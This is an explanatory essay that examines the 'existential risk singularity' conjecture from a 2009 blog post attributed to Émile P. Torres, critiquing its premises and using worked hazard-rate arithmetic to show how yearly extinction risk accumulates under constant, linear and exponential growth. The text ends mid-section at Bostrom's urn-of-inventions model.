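# The existential risk singularity: what follows if new threats to humanity arrive faster than they can be managed

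## The argument and where it came from

The existential risk singularity is the conjecture that new ways for humanity to destroy itself may one day appear faster than people can understand them, let alone guard against them. It rests on the observations that new technologies bring such dangers and that technology seems to develop faster and faster. An existential risk is, roughly, a threat of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin. Before 1945, almost the only one was the impact of a very large asteroid or comet. Nuclear weapons added another, and people who study the subject expect engineered diseases, self-replicating machines and badly designed artificial intelligence to add more.

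The idea appears under this name in *An Existential Risk Singularity?*, a blog post of about 850 words dated 25 March 2009. Its author imagines a time when the "rate of existential risk creation" exceeds people's ability to make sense of the new dangers, and briefly adds their ability to reduce and control them. The author is tentative, asking at the end whether this point is near and conceding in a caption that the curve of rising danger "may or may not be exponential".

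The post is unsigned, but its author was almost certainly the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who then wrote as Philippe Verdoux. *Curriculum Vitae* (Verdoux 2008), on the blog's profile page, lists a philosophy degree and the Schlaretzki Prize from the University of Maryland, a master's in neuroscience from Brandeis and a year at Harvard. A later CV by Torres, whose legal name is Phillip John Torres, lists the same degrees and prize. It also includes the journal article *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux 2009), which repeated the post's argument at greater length that December. On 28 December, Torres called that article "my recent paper" in *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009).

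### Kurzweil's curve and Bostrom's list

Half of the idea comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He plots milestones of evolution and technology on a logarithmic scale and finds that the gaps between them shrink, from two billion years between the origin of life and cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil extrapolates to a "Singularity" around 2045, which Torres describes as the point where technological change becomes too fast for any human to comprehend.

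The other half comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted harms by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also called such risks a recent phenomenon and traced most of the serious ones to technology. Torres compared the 23 entries on Bostrom's list with the one or two dangers that existed before 1945, and got a roughly twelvefold increase in a century.

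The conjecture takes Kurzweil's definition of the singularity and replaces "technological change" with "existential risk creation." Verdoux more or less admits this in the December article, remarking that the definition "syntactically parallels" Kurzweil's.

The worry predates the term "existential risk singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, thought the world had become "undersized and underorganized" for the technology developing within it. He attributed the crisis to the speed of progress, its probable further acceleration, and the fact that human effects had reached the scale of the Earth, so that people could no longer absorb them by spreading into new territory. He did not think doom was certain. His remedy, which *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, was to make "small, correct decisions" day by day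 or year by year. The computer scientist Bill Joy added a concern about who would hold the power. In a *Wired* article of 2000, which Verdoux quotes, he warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of accident and abuse "within the reach of individuals or small groups", because knowledge alone would be enough. Joy wanted to give up some lines of research altogether. The astronomer Martin Rees, in a book of 2003, surveyed the full range of dangers and gave civilisation perhaps even odds of lasting the century, a figure that Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, consider "of little scientific or academic value". Acceleration, a finite planet, widening access and a multiplying list of threats were therefore all in print by 2003. Torres recast them as a comparison between the rate at which new threats arrive and the rate at which they can be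 managed.

### What "singularity" means here

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity grows without bound. If a quantity first doubles in ten years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within twenty years and has no finite value at year twenty. By contrast, exponential growth, such as doubling every ten years, gives a finite value at any given date. So does the "exponentially exponential" growth that Torres mentions, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

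Under the 2009 definition, an existential risk singularity occurs when new dangers start to appear faster than people can bring them under control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new danger appears per decade, that this rate doubles every twenty years, and that people can bring four new dangers per decade under control. After forty years the two rates are equal, and from then on uncontrolled dangers accumulate. That would be a singularity, even though every quantity remains finite. If the capacity for control also doubled every twenty years, the rate of new dangers would never overtake it. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends as much on the capacity for control as on the rate of new dangers, but Torres drew graphs only of the dangers.

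### Three claims under one name

The phrase also conflates three claims that don't imply one another: that dangers will grow beyond human understanding, that they will grow beyond human control, and that extinction will become nearly certain.

Comprehension and control often don't go together, although the March definition starts with comprehension and then brings in control as though they did. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox about a century before anyone had identified a virus, so people can control a danger they understand poorly. They can also foresee a danger and fail to prevent it. As Bostrom notes, people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

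The claim that extinction would be nearly certain goes further still, and it isn't in the March post. It appears in December, when Verdoux writes that such a singularity "would virtually guarantee the self-immolation of our species". Loss of control isn't enough to support this claim, since a danger can be wholly out of control and still very unlikely to kill everyone. Torres seems to have noticed the gap, because the blog post of 28 December makes the near-certainty true "by stipulative definition". Torres may define the singularity as the point after which extinction is nearly certain, but then evidence that dangers are outrunning human understanding is no longer evidence that the singularity is coming. Someone would also have to show that extinction is nearly certain.

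### Hazards, states and transitions

Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers permanent stagnation and lasting tyranny as well as extinction, but calculations about survival are simplest for extinction alone, because it either has or has not happened by a given date. An *annihilation scenario* is one distinct way extinction could happen, such as an engineered pandemic.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Imagine that somebody throws a die every New Year's Eve and that a six ends the world. The chance of surviving ten throws is only about 16 percent, but the hazard rate remains one in six for each year the world reaches. The conjecture concerns a hazard rate that rises, as if every new danger made another face of the die deadly.

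A *managed danger* is one whose yearly risk people have brought close to zero. Sometimes knowledge is enough. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have. Other dangers call for defences or rules. Bostrom thinks humanity would have a good chance of deflecting an approaching asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket if astronomers spotted it in time. He also suggests that engineers could prevent accidents with self-replicating nanobots by confining them to sealed environments or making them depend on a rare chemical.

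Nuclear technology also gives an example of each of the two basic kinds of risk. The test explosion of 1945 was a *transition risk*, a one-time danger from introducing something new that ends once the step has been survived. Bostrom counts it as an existential risk for its time because he defines risk relative to what people knew, and they weren't sure of the outcome. The arsenals that followed are a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. In the die analogy, a transition risk is a single extra throw, and a state risk is a mark that stays on the yearly die until somebody removes it.

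The distinction between transition risks and state risks matters because Torres's definition and evidence measure different things. The definition concerns the rate at which new dangers appear, while the twelvefold count includes every danger on the list, old and new. If inventions brought only transition risks, the danger in any year would depend on the number of risky inventions made that year. If they leave state risks behind, it depends on the accumulated stock of risks, minus any that people have managed. When equally risky inventions arrive at a steady rate, the yearly number stays level while the stock keeps growing. The two rise at the same pace only under exponential growth, and whether growth is exponential is the question at issue.

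### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Technology grows exponentially.
2. Technology creates existential risks.
3. Those risks grow along with the technology.
4. Humanity's capacity to manage them grows more slowly.
5. Therefore existential catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

The claim that technology grows exponentially rests on Kurzweil's authority. This support is weaker than it looks, because transistor counts describe only one industry and a chart of milestones depends on who picks the milestones. Verdoux is careful to attribute the premise, in brackets, to transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings.

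The claim that technology creates existential risks is the best-supported step in the argument, though part of its support comes from forecasts. Bostrom divides his list into four categories and finds that human activity is behind the top risks in each, but several of the worst involve machines that nobody had built when he wrote.

As evidence that the risks are growing, Torres offers the count and a handful of probability estimates, from the very low chance of an asteroid impact to Bostrom's and Rees's guesses about the coming century. In December Verdoux adds an argument intended as a deduction: the gravest risks come from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics; these technologies are developing exponentially; so the gravest risks are growing exponentially too. This isn't valid as it stands, because if every doubling of computing power brought exactly one new danger, exponential growth in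 computing would produce new dangers at a steady pace. Verdoux tries to close the gap by appealing to dual use, the fact that the same tool can serve good and bad ends. If, as Kurzweil says, the benefits of these technologies are expanding exponentially, the dangers might be too. There is something to this, but protection is one of the benefits. If benefit and danger really are "twin siblings", as Verdoux has it, then vaccines and detectors should develop alongside the weapons.

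It is also unclear what is growing. Torres points out in a footnote that "existential risk" can mean a type of danger or a particular instance of one. If the instances multiplied while the number of types stayed the same, for example because more laboratories became able to make the same pathogen, the chance of disaster would still rise.

The fourth premise gets no defence, though everything after it depends on it. Verdoux grants that defensive technology will most likely accelerate too. Torres goes further and allows that the growth of risks "may be matched by an exactly similar growth of defensive technologies", explaining that the focus on danger was deliberate and meant to assess the drawbacks of advanced technology. That focus is fair in a warning, but it gives no reason to think that defences will grow more slowly than the risks.

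Torres did not treat the race as lost, either. The March post calls the conjecture, in an aside, "yet another reason for developing posthumans", meaning people whose capacities technology has radically extended. In the December article, Verdoux argues that banning whole fields of research would drive them underground, and that enhanced minds might be better at understanding and controlling the new dangers. The idea that people can deliberately increase their capacity to manage risk is hard to reconcile with a singularity that guarantees extinction by definition.

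Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because they cover how many dangers there are and how well people manage them, but not how deadly each one is. Suppose that nobody ever manages any danger and that new one-off dangers keep arriving forever, but that the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the second 1 in 2,000, the third 1 in 4,000, and so on. These chances add up to no more than 1 in 500, so humanity would probably survive them all. Catastrophe becomes nearly certain only if the yearly hazard rate stays high enough for long enough.

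## How yearly risk adds up: constant, linear and exponential growth

Actuaries and engineers have long used the yearly chance of death or failure to calculate how likely a person or machine is to last a given number of years. The same calculation gives a species' chance of surviving a century or a million years, and it shows how high the hazard rate has to be, and for how long, before catastrophe is nearly certain.

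### From a yearly chance to a survival curve

For the fatal die, the chance of surviving ten years is 5/6 to the tenth power. If the die were different each year, the chance of surviving all ten would still be the yearly chances of survival multiplied together.

Long products are awkward, and a real catastrophe can happen on any day of the year. Statisticians therefore cut time into thin slices. If the hazard rate is h per year and the year has n slices, the chance of surviving one slice is about 1 − h/n, and the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − h/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Powers of e have the convenient property that multiplying them means adding their exponents, so e^(−h₁) times e^(−h₂) is e^(−(h₁ + h₂)). Instead of multiplying chances of survival, one can add up hazards:

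S(T) = exp(−H(T))

Here S(T) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened T years from now, and exp(x) means e^x. H(T) is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up from now to T, which is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over that time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect* that the probability of survival decays exponentially in that area.

When H is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, but the two diverge as H grows. An H of 0.01 means a 0.995 percent chance of catastrophe, an H of 1 means 63 percent, and an H of 3 means 95 percent. The hazard rate can also exceed one, because it describes the danger at a moment, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour for only five minutes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technological danger, use "cumulative risk" for the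 area under the curve, as here. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the same phrase for the probability of at least one catastrophe, which over N centuries with a risk r in each is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

The formula also means that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the total, H. Ten years at 1 percent a year and a thousand years at 0.01 percent both give an H of 0.1, and therefore a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance reaches 1 percent when H reaches 0.01005, 50 percent when H reaches 0.693, and 99 percent when H reaches 4.605.

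### Three shapes for the hazard

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. If it is always c per year, then

H(T) = cT

A radioactive atom has a constant risk of decay, so one that has lasted a million years is no more likely to decay tomorrow than it was on its first day. Very few animals have a constant risk of death, but *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) mentions one mammal, the naked mole-rat, whose risk stays nearly constant with age.

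In the linear case the hazard rises by the same amount every year. If it starts at h₀ and goes up by another h₀ each year, the area under the line is a rectangle of height h₀ with a triangle on top, and

H(T) = h₀(T + T²/2)

For large T the square dominates, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the cumulative risk.

Exponential growth means that the hazard doubles at regular intervals. Write the hazard at time t as h₀e^(kt), where k is 0.693 divided by the doubling time. Then

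H(T) = (h₀/k)(e^(kT) − 1)

A hazard that grows exponentially follows Gompertz's law, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed for human mortality in 1825. Ord notes that the hazard does rise exponentially in later life, and suggests that human lifespan may have no hard upper limit, only a hazard that grows too fast for anyone to survive for long. William Makeham later added a constant to the formula for deaths that have little to do with age. A model of a species' risk would need a similar constant for asteroids, though it would soon become negligible if the exponential term kept doubling.

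Under exponential growth, the cumulative risk so far equals the rise in the hazard since the start, divided by k. If the hazard doubles every ten years, 1/k is about 14.4 years, so once growth is well under way, the cumulative risk is about the same as 14 years of risk at the present level. Each new decade also adds slightly more risk than all the earlier decades combined. A century of safety would therefore be fairly weak evidence about the next twenty years.

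### A worked example

The three cases here start with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. In the first, the hazard stays constant, which adds up to roughly 1 percent over a century. In the second, it rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, and in the third, it doubles every ten years. The starting figure is illustrative, and the results are calculated from the three formulas rather than taken from published estimates of the risk to humanity.

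| | Constant | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate after 100 years | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10.24% |
| Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | 0.5% | 12% | 4.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | 1.0% | 40% | 77% |
| Years until the chance reaches 1% | 101 | 13 | 30 |
| Years until it reaches 50% | 6,930 | 117 | 89 |
| Years until it reaches 99% | 46,050 | 302 | 116 |
| Years from 1% to 99% | 45,950 | 289 | 86 |

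If the yearly risk stays constant, the cumulative chance of catastrophe takes nearly seven thousand years to reach one half, which is longer than writing has existed. It reaches one half within about 120 years if the yearly risk starts at the same level but grows, whether linearly or exponentially.

The gap between linear and exponential growth is much smaller, and linear growth carries the higher cumulative risk until about year 77. After fifty years, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is 12 percent with the linear hazard and 4.4 percent with the exponential one. Linear growth leads for this long partly because of the numbers chosen for the example. Adding 0.01 percentage points a year doubles the linear hazard in the first year, while the exponential hazard takes ten years to double. If the linear hazard instead started with the same slope as the exponential one, the cumulative chance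 of catastrophe would take about 433 years to reach 50 percent.

Linear growth in risk can be just as alarming as exponential growth within a human lifetime if the slope is steep enough. *An Existential Risk Singularity?* leaves open, in a caption, whether its curve is exponential, but this weakens its argument less than it seems to. However, the caption doesn't give a starting level or growth rate for either curve, and neither can be used to estimate a date without those numbers.

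Torres's count of dangers, which rose twelvefold in a century, gives a rough estimate of the growth rate. The count doubled about 3.6 times, or once every 28 years. If the yearly risk grew at the same rate, which is a large assumption, and started at 0.01 percent, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 50 percent after about 207 years. That is far less time than it would take at a constant risk, but more than twice as long as if the risk doubled every ten years.

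The cumulative risk also depends on how long the doubling lasts. If the hazard doubles every ten years for fifty years, reaching 0.32 percent a year, and then stays there, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 250 years instead of 89. The hazard is the same in both cases for the first fifty years, so no record of catastrophes or near misses from that period could tell them apart.

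### Why a safer start helps so little

If the hazard is constant, making it ten times smaller would move the point of even odds from 6,930 years to 69,300, because H is the hazard times the number of years.

In the linear case the delay is smaller, because H grows roughly with the square of time. A tenfold cut in the hazard multiplies the wait for even odds by about the square root of ten, from 117 years to 371. This assumes that the cut applies to the yearly increase as well as the starting level. If only the starting level were ten times lower, and the hazard still rose by 0.01 percentage points a year, even odds would come only about a year later.

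With exponential growth, the same tenfold cut in the starting hazard adds 33 years, because a hazard that doubles every decade grows tenfold in 3.3 doublings and then follows the same curve as before. A thousandfold cut adds a century. Leaving the starting hazard alone but slowing its growth, so that it doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, adds 69 years. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) reports the same insensitivity to starting risk in a model where the number of dangerous groups grows exponentially. In that model, a tenfold lower starting risk moved the whole curve by only about five years.

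If risk grows exponentially, a rough estimate of how dangerous the world is today is enough, because a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a few decades at most. But the forecast then depends almost entirely on the doubling time and on the doubling continuing, and nobody has measured either for the danger of extinction.

#### Nine doublings from 1 percent to 99 percent

Exponential growth also makes the period of danger short compared with the safe time before it. The cumulative risk is 0.01005 when the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and 4.605 when it is 99 percent, so to get from one to the other, H has to grow by a factor of 458. How long that takes depends on the shape of the hazard:

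- With a constant hazard, H grows in proportion to time, so the elapsed time has to grow 458-fold.
- With a linear hazard, the elapsed time has to grow by roughly the square root of 458, about 21-fold.
- With an exponential hazard, H itself doubles once every doubling time, so the climb takes a fixed number of doublings, however long the calm before it.

That number is the logarithm of 458 to base 2, which is 8.84. It does not depend on the starting hazard. If the doubling time is ten years, the rise takes about 88 years, whether it begins in thirty years or in three hundred. If the doubling time is two years, the figure Kurzweil and others use for computing power, the rise takes about 18 years.

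The result holds only once growth is well under way, because it ignores the "−1" in the formula for H. Nine doublings is therefore the longest the chance of catastrophe can take to climb from 1 to 99 percent. In the worked example, the hazard has doubled about three times before the chance reaches 1 percent, and the climb takes 86 years, just short of the limit. If the hazard started at 1 percent a year, the chance would pass 1 percent within the first year and reach 99 percent about 49 years later.

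Exponential growth is the closest the mathematics comes to a singularity. On a graph covering thousands of years, the chance of catastrophe would stay close to zero and then rise sharply to nearly one over a few doublings. The rise looks sudden mostly because of the scale, and on a graph covering two centuries the same curve is a gentle S.

### When long-run survival is possible

Under all three hazards in the example, the cumulative risk H grows without limit over time. Under other hazards, it can level off at a finite total. These are the only two possibilities, because a hazard rate can't be negative and so H never decreases.

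If the risk adds up to a finite total X, the survival probability falls toward e^(−X) but never below it. That limit is always greater than zero, so there is some chance that catastrophe never happens. The chance is 37 percent if X is 1 and 0.7 percent if X is 5.

If the cumulative risk H grows without limit, the chance of surviving forever is zero, because the survival probability eventually falls below any positive number. For example, it drops below one in a million once H passes 13.8.

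Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that survival has a positive probability if and only if cumulative risk is finite. Roughly, they say, catastrophe is avoidable only if the world is "on track eventually to grow ever safer". Statisticians usually require cumulative hazard to grow without limit, so that everything dies at some point. Ord reaches the same condition as Trammell and Aschenbrenner by observing that if cumulative hazard stays bounded, a thing has a nonzero chance of lasting forever.

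The condition is awkward for the five-step argument because it shows that eventual catastrophe doesn't require exponential growth in technology or danger, or any growth at all. With a constant hazard, cT already grows without limit, so a fixed yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. Exponential growth makes it likely to happen sooner.

Halting technological progress therefore doesn't prevent eventual catastrophe unless it brings the yearly risk to zero. In their basic model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every level of technology carries some risk, which persists for as long as a society stays at that level. They imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would live through the century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end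 in catastrophe. This conclusion depends on treating the danger as a state risk. If all the danger came from the moment of invention, a society that invented nothing new would face none.

#### How fast the hazard has to fall

It is tempting to think that the hazard only has to fall toward zero, but that isn't enough. It has to fall fast enough.

Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and falls to 1/(100 + t) after t years. It halves in the first century and reaches a tenth of its initial level after 900 years. The cumulative hazard still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The probability of surviving t years is 100/(100 + t), which is 50 percent after a century, 10 percent after 900 years and 1 percent after 9,900. Ord describes a survival curve of this shape, in which the chance of lasting three times some initial age is a third and the chance of lasting four times that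 age is a quarter. The average lifetime on such a curve is infinite, even though the chance of surviving forever is zero.

If the hazard starts at the same 1 percent but shrinks with the square of time, as 100/(100 + t)², it falls to a quarter of its initial level after a century. The cumulative risk never exceeds 1, so the survival probability never falls below about 37 percent. After 900 years it is 41 percent, and 90 percent of the total cumulative risk has passed. The previous hazard also starts at 1 percent and falls toward zero, but it leaves no chance of permanent survival.

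If the hazard falls as 1/t raised to some power, cumulative risk is finite when the power is greater than one and infinite otherwise. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while separate policies and safety tools shrink the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)², so the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). For k below one, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). The chance of permanent survival is 14 percent if k is 0.5, about 1 in 22,000 if k is 0.9, and zero if k is 1, because cumulative risk is then infinite. Danger grows in all three cases, so permanent survival depends on how much faster protection grows.

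Making dangerous years rarer doesn't help by itself either. Suppose the world is perfectly safe except in years 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each of which brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. The gaps grow tenfold each time, but infinitely many equal risks still add up without limit. The chances in the earlier example (1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and so on) have a finite total because each is half the last.

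### "Certain eventually" and "likely this century"

The claim that extinction is eventually certain is weak, because even a small constant natural risk would make it true. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, the chance of extinction would reach one half after about 600,000 years and approach certainty after a few million. If "virtually guarantee" meant only that humanity ends at some point, Verdoux's conclusion would already have been true of people in the Stone Age. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem by leaving natural risks out of their calculation, so a civilisation that never destroys itself but is eventually wiped out by an asteroid counts as having survived.

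The same distinction applies to optimistic views. According to the time of perils hypothesis, as Thorstad describes it, existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If that level is constant, cumulative risk is still infinite and extinction is eventually certain. This hardly counts against the hypothesis, because at a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of extinction would take about 69 million years to reach 50%.

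Very long futures require very small risks. Thorstad examines a claim by Bostrom about the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, in a scenario where the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long at constant risk, Thorstad calculates that the risk per century can be no higher than about 1.6 in a million, though his formula gives closer to 1.8. Both figures are around a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many people in the field have estimated for this century.

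Those estimates are about a single century, and it is easy to read too much into them. Thorstad cites a figure of 16.6 percent from an earlier book by Ord, about one in six. If that is the risk for the next hundred years, the cumulative risk over the century is 0.18. A great many curves have that area under them, and they lead to very different futures:

| Shape of the hazard, given a one in six risk over the next 100 years | Years until even odds | Risk in the following century, for those who reach it |
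|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 1 in 6 |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 195 | 42% |
| Doubling every ten years | 119 | Almost 100% |

This too is arithmetic and not part of Ord's estimate. Someone can accept his figure without taking a view on the existential risk singularity, because the figure is for how much danger there is this century and the conjecture is about how the danger changes over time. Conversely, a hazard could be doubling steadily and still be so small that this century is almost entirely safe.

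### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The calculations so far treat the hazard as known. In practice people are unsure of it, and averaging over its possible values changes the survival curve.

Ord considers a constant but unknown hazard that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum K. For each possible value, the chance of survival falls exponentially. The average across all values falls much more slowly, because survival at high hazards soon becomes almost impossible and the low-hazard cases then make up most of the average. After a long time T, the average survival probability is about 1/(KT), and the estimated hazard for those who have survived falls as 1/T. The estimate falls because surviving is evidence that the hazard was low all along, even though the hazard itself hasn't changed. Ord distinguishes this from becoming more robust.

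Uncertainty about the hazard can have a large effect. If the hazard is constant but lies somewhere between zero and 0.02 percent a year, with an average still of 0.01 percent, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 7,970 years, a little later than before. But it takes about 500,000 years to reach 99 percent, compared with 46,050 when the rate is known. If the hazard doubles every ten years and the same uncertainty applies to its starting value, the chance reaches 50 percent after 91 years and 99 percent after 151, compared with 89 and 116 when the starting value is known. Ord finds that this kind of uncertainty can make an object's expected remaining life grow with age even if its hazard rises as a high power of time, but not if the hazard rises exponentially.

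The shape of the curve is a deeper uncertainty. Someone might think there is an 80 percent chance that the hazard will double every ten years forever, and a 20 percent chance that it will follow the falling curve 100/(100 + t)², which gives a 37 percent chance of permanent survival. The chance of permanent survival on the doubling curve is zero, so the overall chance is 20 percent of 37 percent, or about 7 percent. Extinction is then very likely but not guaranteed. Calling self-destruction virtually guaranteed, as Verdoux does, requires being almost sure that the hazard will never fall fast enough to keep its total small.

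## Does the number of dangers keep growing?

*An Existential Risk Singularity?* gets its twelvefold rise by comparing the 23 entries on Bostrom's list with about two dangers from before 1945. The result depends heavily on that earlier count. The rise would be twenty-threefold with one earlier danger, as Bostrom's own account suggests, and less than eightfold with three.

The later of the two dates, 2045, was still 36 years away when the post appeared. Torres reasoned that people expected many of the listed dangers within three decades, but then wrote that the number "increased" roughly twelvefold, as if the rise had already happened. Two figures also can't show that growth is exponential, because a rise from 2 to 23 in a hundred years fits a steady rate of about one new danger every five years just as well.

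### What is on the list

Bostrom sorted his entries into four groups. In the eleven "bangs", the only clear annihilation scenarios, intelligent life on Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In the five "crunches", people survive but never develop into something beyond present-day humanity. In the four "shrieks", they do develop, but into a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. In the three "whimpers", an advanced civilisation slowly loses what was valuable about it.

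Each group contains an entry called "something unforeseen", so four of the 23 are placeholders. Nanotechnology appears twice, once for deliberate misuse and once for accidents, and badly designed superintelligence appears as both a bang and a shriek. One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which further progress proves too difficult, so it is strange to count it as a danger created by technological progress. At least four of the listed dangers (asteroids, natural diseases, hostile aliens and the shutdown of a simulated universe) also threatened humanity long before 1945, if they threaten it now.

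Without the placeholders and the two duplicates, the list has 17 entries, four of them old, so the total rose about fourfold. The number of bangs alone rose threefold, from three to nine. A threefold rise over a century means a doubling time of 63 years, compared with 28 years for a twelvefold rise. These recounts are no more authoritative than the original count, but they use the same list and are at least as reasonable.

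The result also depends on how unlikely a danger must be to be left off the list. Bostrom left out solar flares, supernovae, black hole explosions, gamma-ray bursts, outbursts from the centre of the galaxy and supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity. Adding these six to both of Torres's counts gives a rise from 8 to 29, which is less than fourfold.

Later lists are shorter. Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020) reproduces two of them: a list of 12 risks from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and one of nine named categories from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. By this measure, the number of dangers fell by more than half in 18 years. Neither a fall nor a rise in the count is good evidence of how dangerous the world has become.

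People also add dangers to a list when they notice them, which can be long after the dangers arise. Torres (2015), in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, argues that nuclear weapons were probably not the first existential risk that humans created. Global warming had begun earlier, and in the 1930s scientists found a warming trend in records going back to 1865. Researchers noticed the danger of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, in 1982 and 1983, almost forty years after the first bombs. By contrast, the ignition of the atmosphere was a serious worry until physicists ruled it out.

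Some of the growth is real, because nobody in 1900 could have built a nuclear arsenal or engineered a virus. But the list can't show how fast the number of dangers is growing, and the conjecture depends on that rate.

### How separate dangers add up

Suppose there are n dangers, each with a chance q of destroying humanity in a given year, and that they are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. Humanity gets through the year only if it escapes all of them, so the yearly risk is

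1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.01 percent, two dangers give a yearly risk of 0.02 percent and 23 give 0.23 percent. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent with two dangers and about 20 percent with 23. As long as the yearly risk is small, it is almost exactly n times q, so it grows nearly in proportion to the number of equal dangers.

New dangers might instead be less likely than the old ones. The table compares three cases. In each, the first danger has a yearly risk of 0.01 percent.

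| Number of dangers | Yearly risk if all are equal | If the second is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on | If each is half as likely as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020% | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| 23 | 0.23% | 0.037% | 0.020% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.052% | 0.020% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.075% | 0.020% |

If each new danger is half as likely as the one before, the yearly risk never exceeds 0.02 percent, however many arrive. Even a constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe, but at 0.02 percent a year the chance of one takes about 3,500 years to reach one half. With 23 equally likely dangers, it takes about 300 years.

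The formula is also easy to misuse with a list like Bostrom's. Splitting nanotechnology into misuse and accidents doesn't make it more dangerous, because the two parts share the original probability. Giving each part the full q would count the same risk twice.

In practice the estimates are far from equal. Ord's figures for the next century, which Dickens sets out in a table of eleven rows, range from about one in a billion for a stellar explosion to one in ten for artificial intelligence that doesn't share human aims. Combined as if they were independent, they total 17.8 percent. Removing seven of the eleven, including nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard, would lower the total only to 17.6 percent. The estimates are subjective, but if they are even roughly right, the total depends very little on the number of dangers, because a few large ones make up nearly all of it.

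### Shared causes and combined disasters

Many of the dangers aren't independent. A world war could bring nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other weapons into use together. In the extreme case, such a war would set off all 23 scenarios, and none of them could happen without it. If the war has a 0.01 percent chance of happening each year, the yearly risk is also 0.01 percent, instead of the 0.23 percent it would be if the scenarios were independent. If the estimate for each danger stays fixed, shared causes lower the chance that at least one of them happens, because the disasters tend to fall in the same years.

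Disasters can also make each other worse, so two that humanity would survive separately could annihilate it if they coincide. In an example from Torres, one catastrophe would kill a billion people on its own and another would kill two billion. If their effects simply add up, three billion die. But if the first is a severe loss of biodiversity and the second a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, the two together might push the global ecosystem past a tipping point and kill six billion.

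This is probably the best reason to think the number of dangers matters, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of dangers. Two dangers make one pair, and 23 make 253. Suppose each kind of lesser disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. Going from two kinds to 23 raises the chance of at least one in a given year about tenfold, from 2 to 21 percent. The chance of two or more in the same year rises 220-fold, from 0.01 to 2.2 percent. If extinction requires disasters to coincide, a steady rise in their number could produce a much steeper rise in the risk, although most of the pairs would probably not interact.

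Torres goes further and thinks several risks will probably strike together rather than one alone. But in the same example, the chance of exactly one disaster in a year is 18 percent, while the chance of more than one is 2.2 percent. Torres would be right only if one disaster set off another more often than not.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because "we cannot un-invent". Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

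One of his examples shows how an inventor could fail to recognise a dangerous invention in advance. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the physicists of 1945 had missed this through a similar mistake, the first atomic test would have ended life on Earth.

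If a fixed share b of the balls is black, the chance of surviving n draws is

(1 − b)^n

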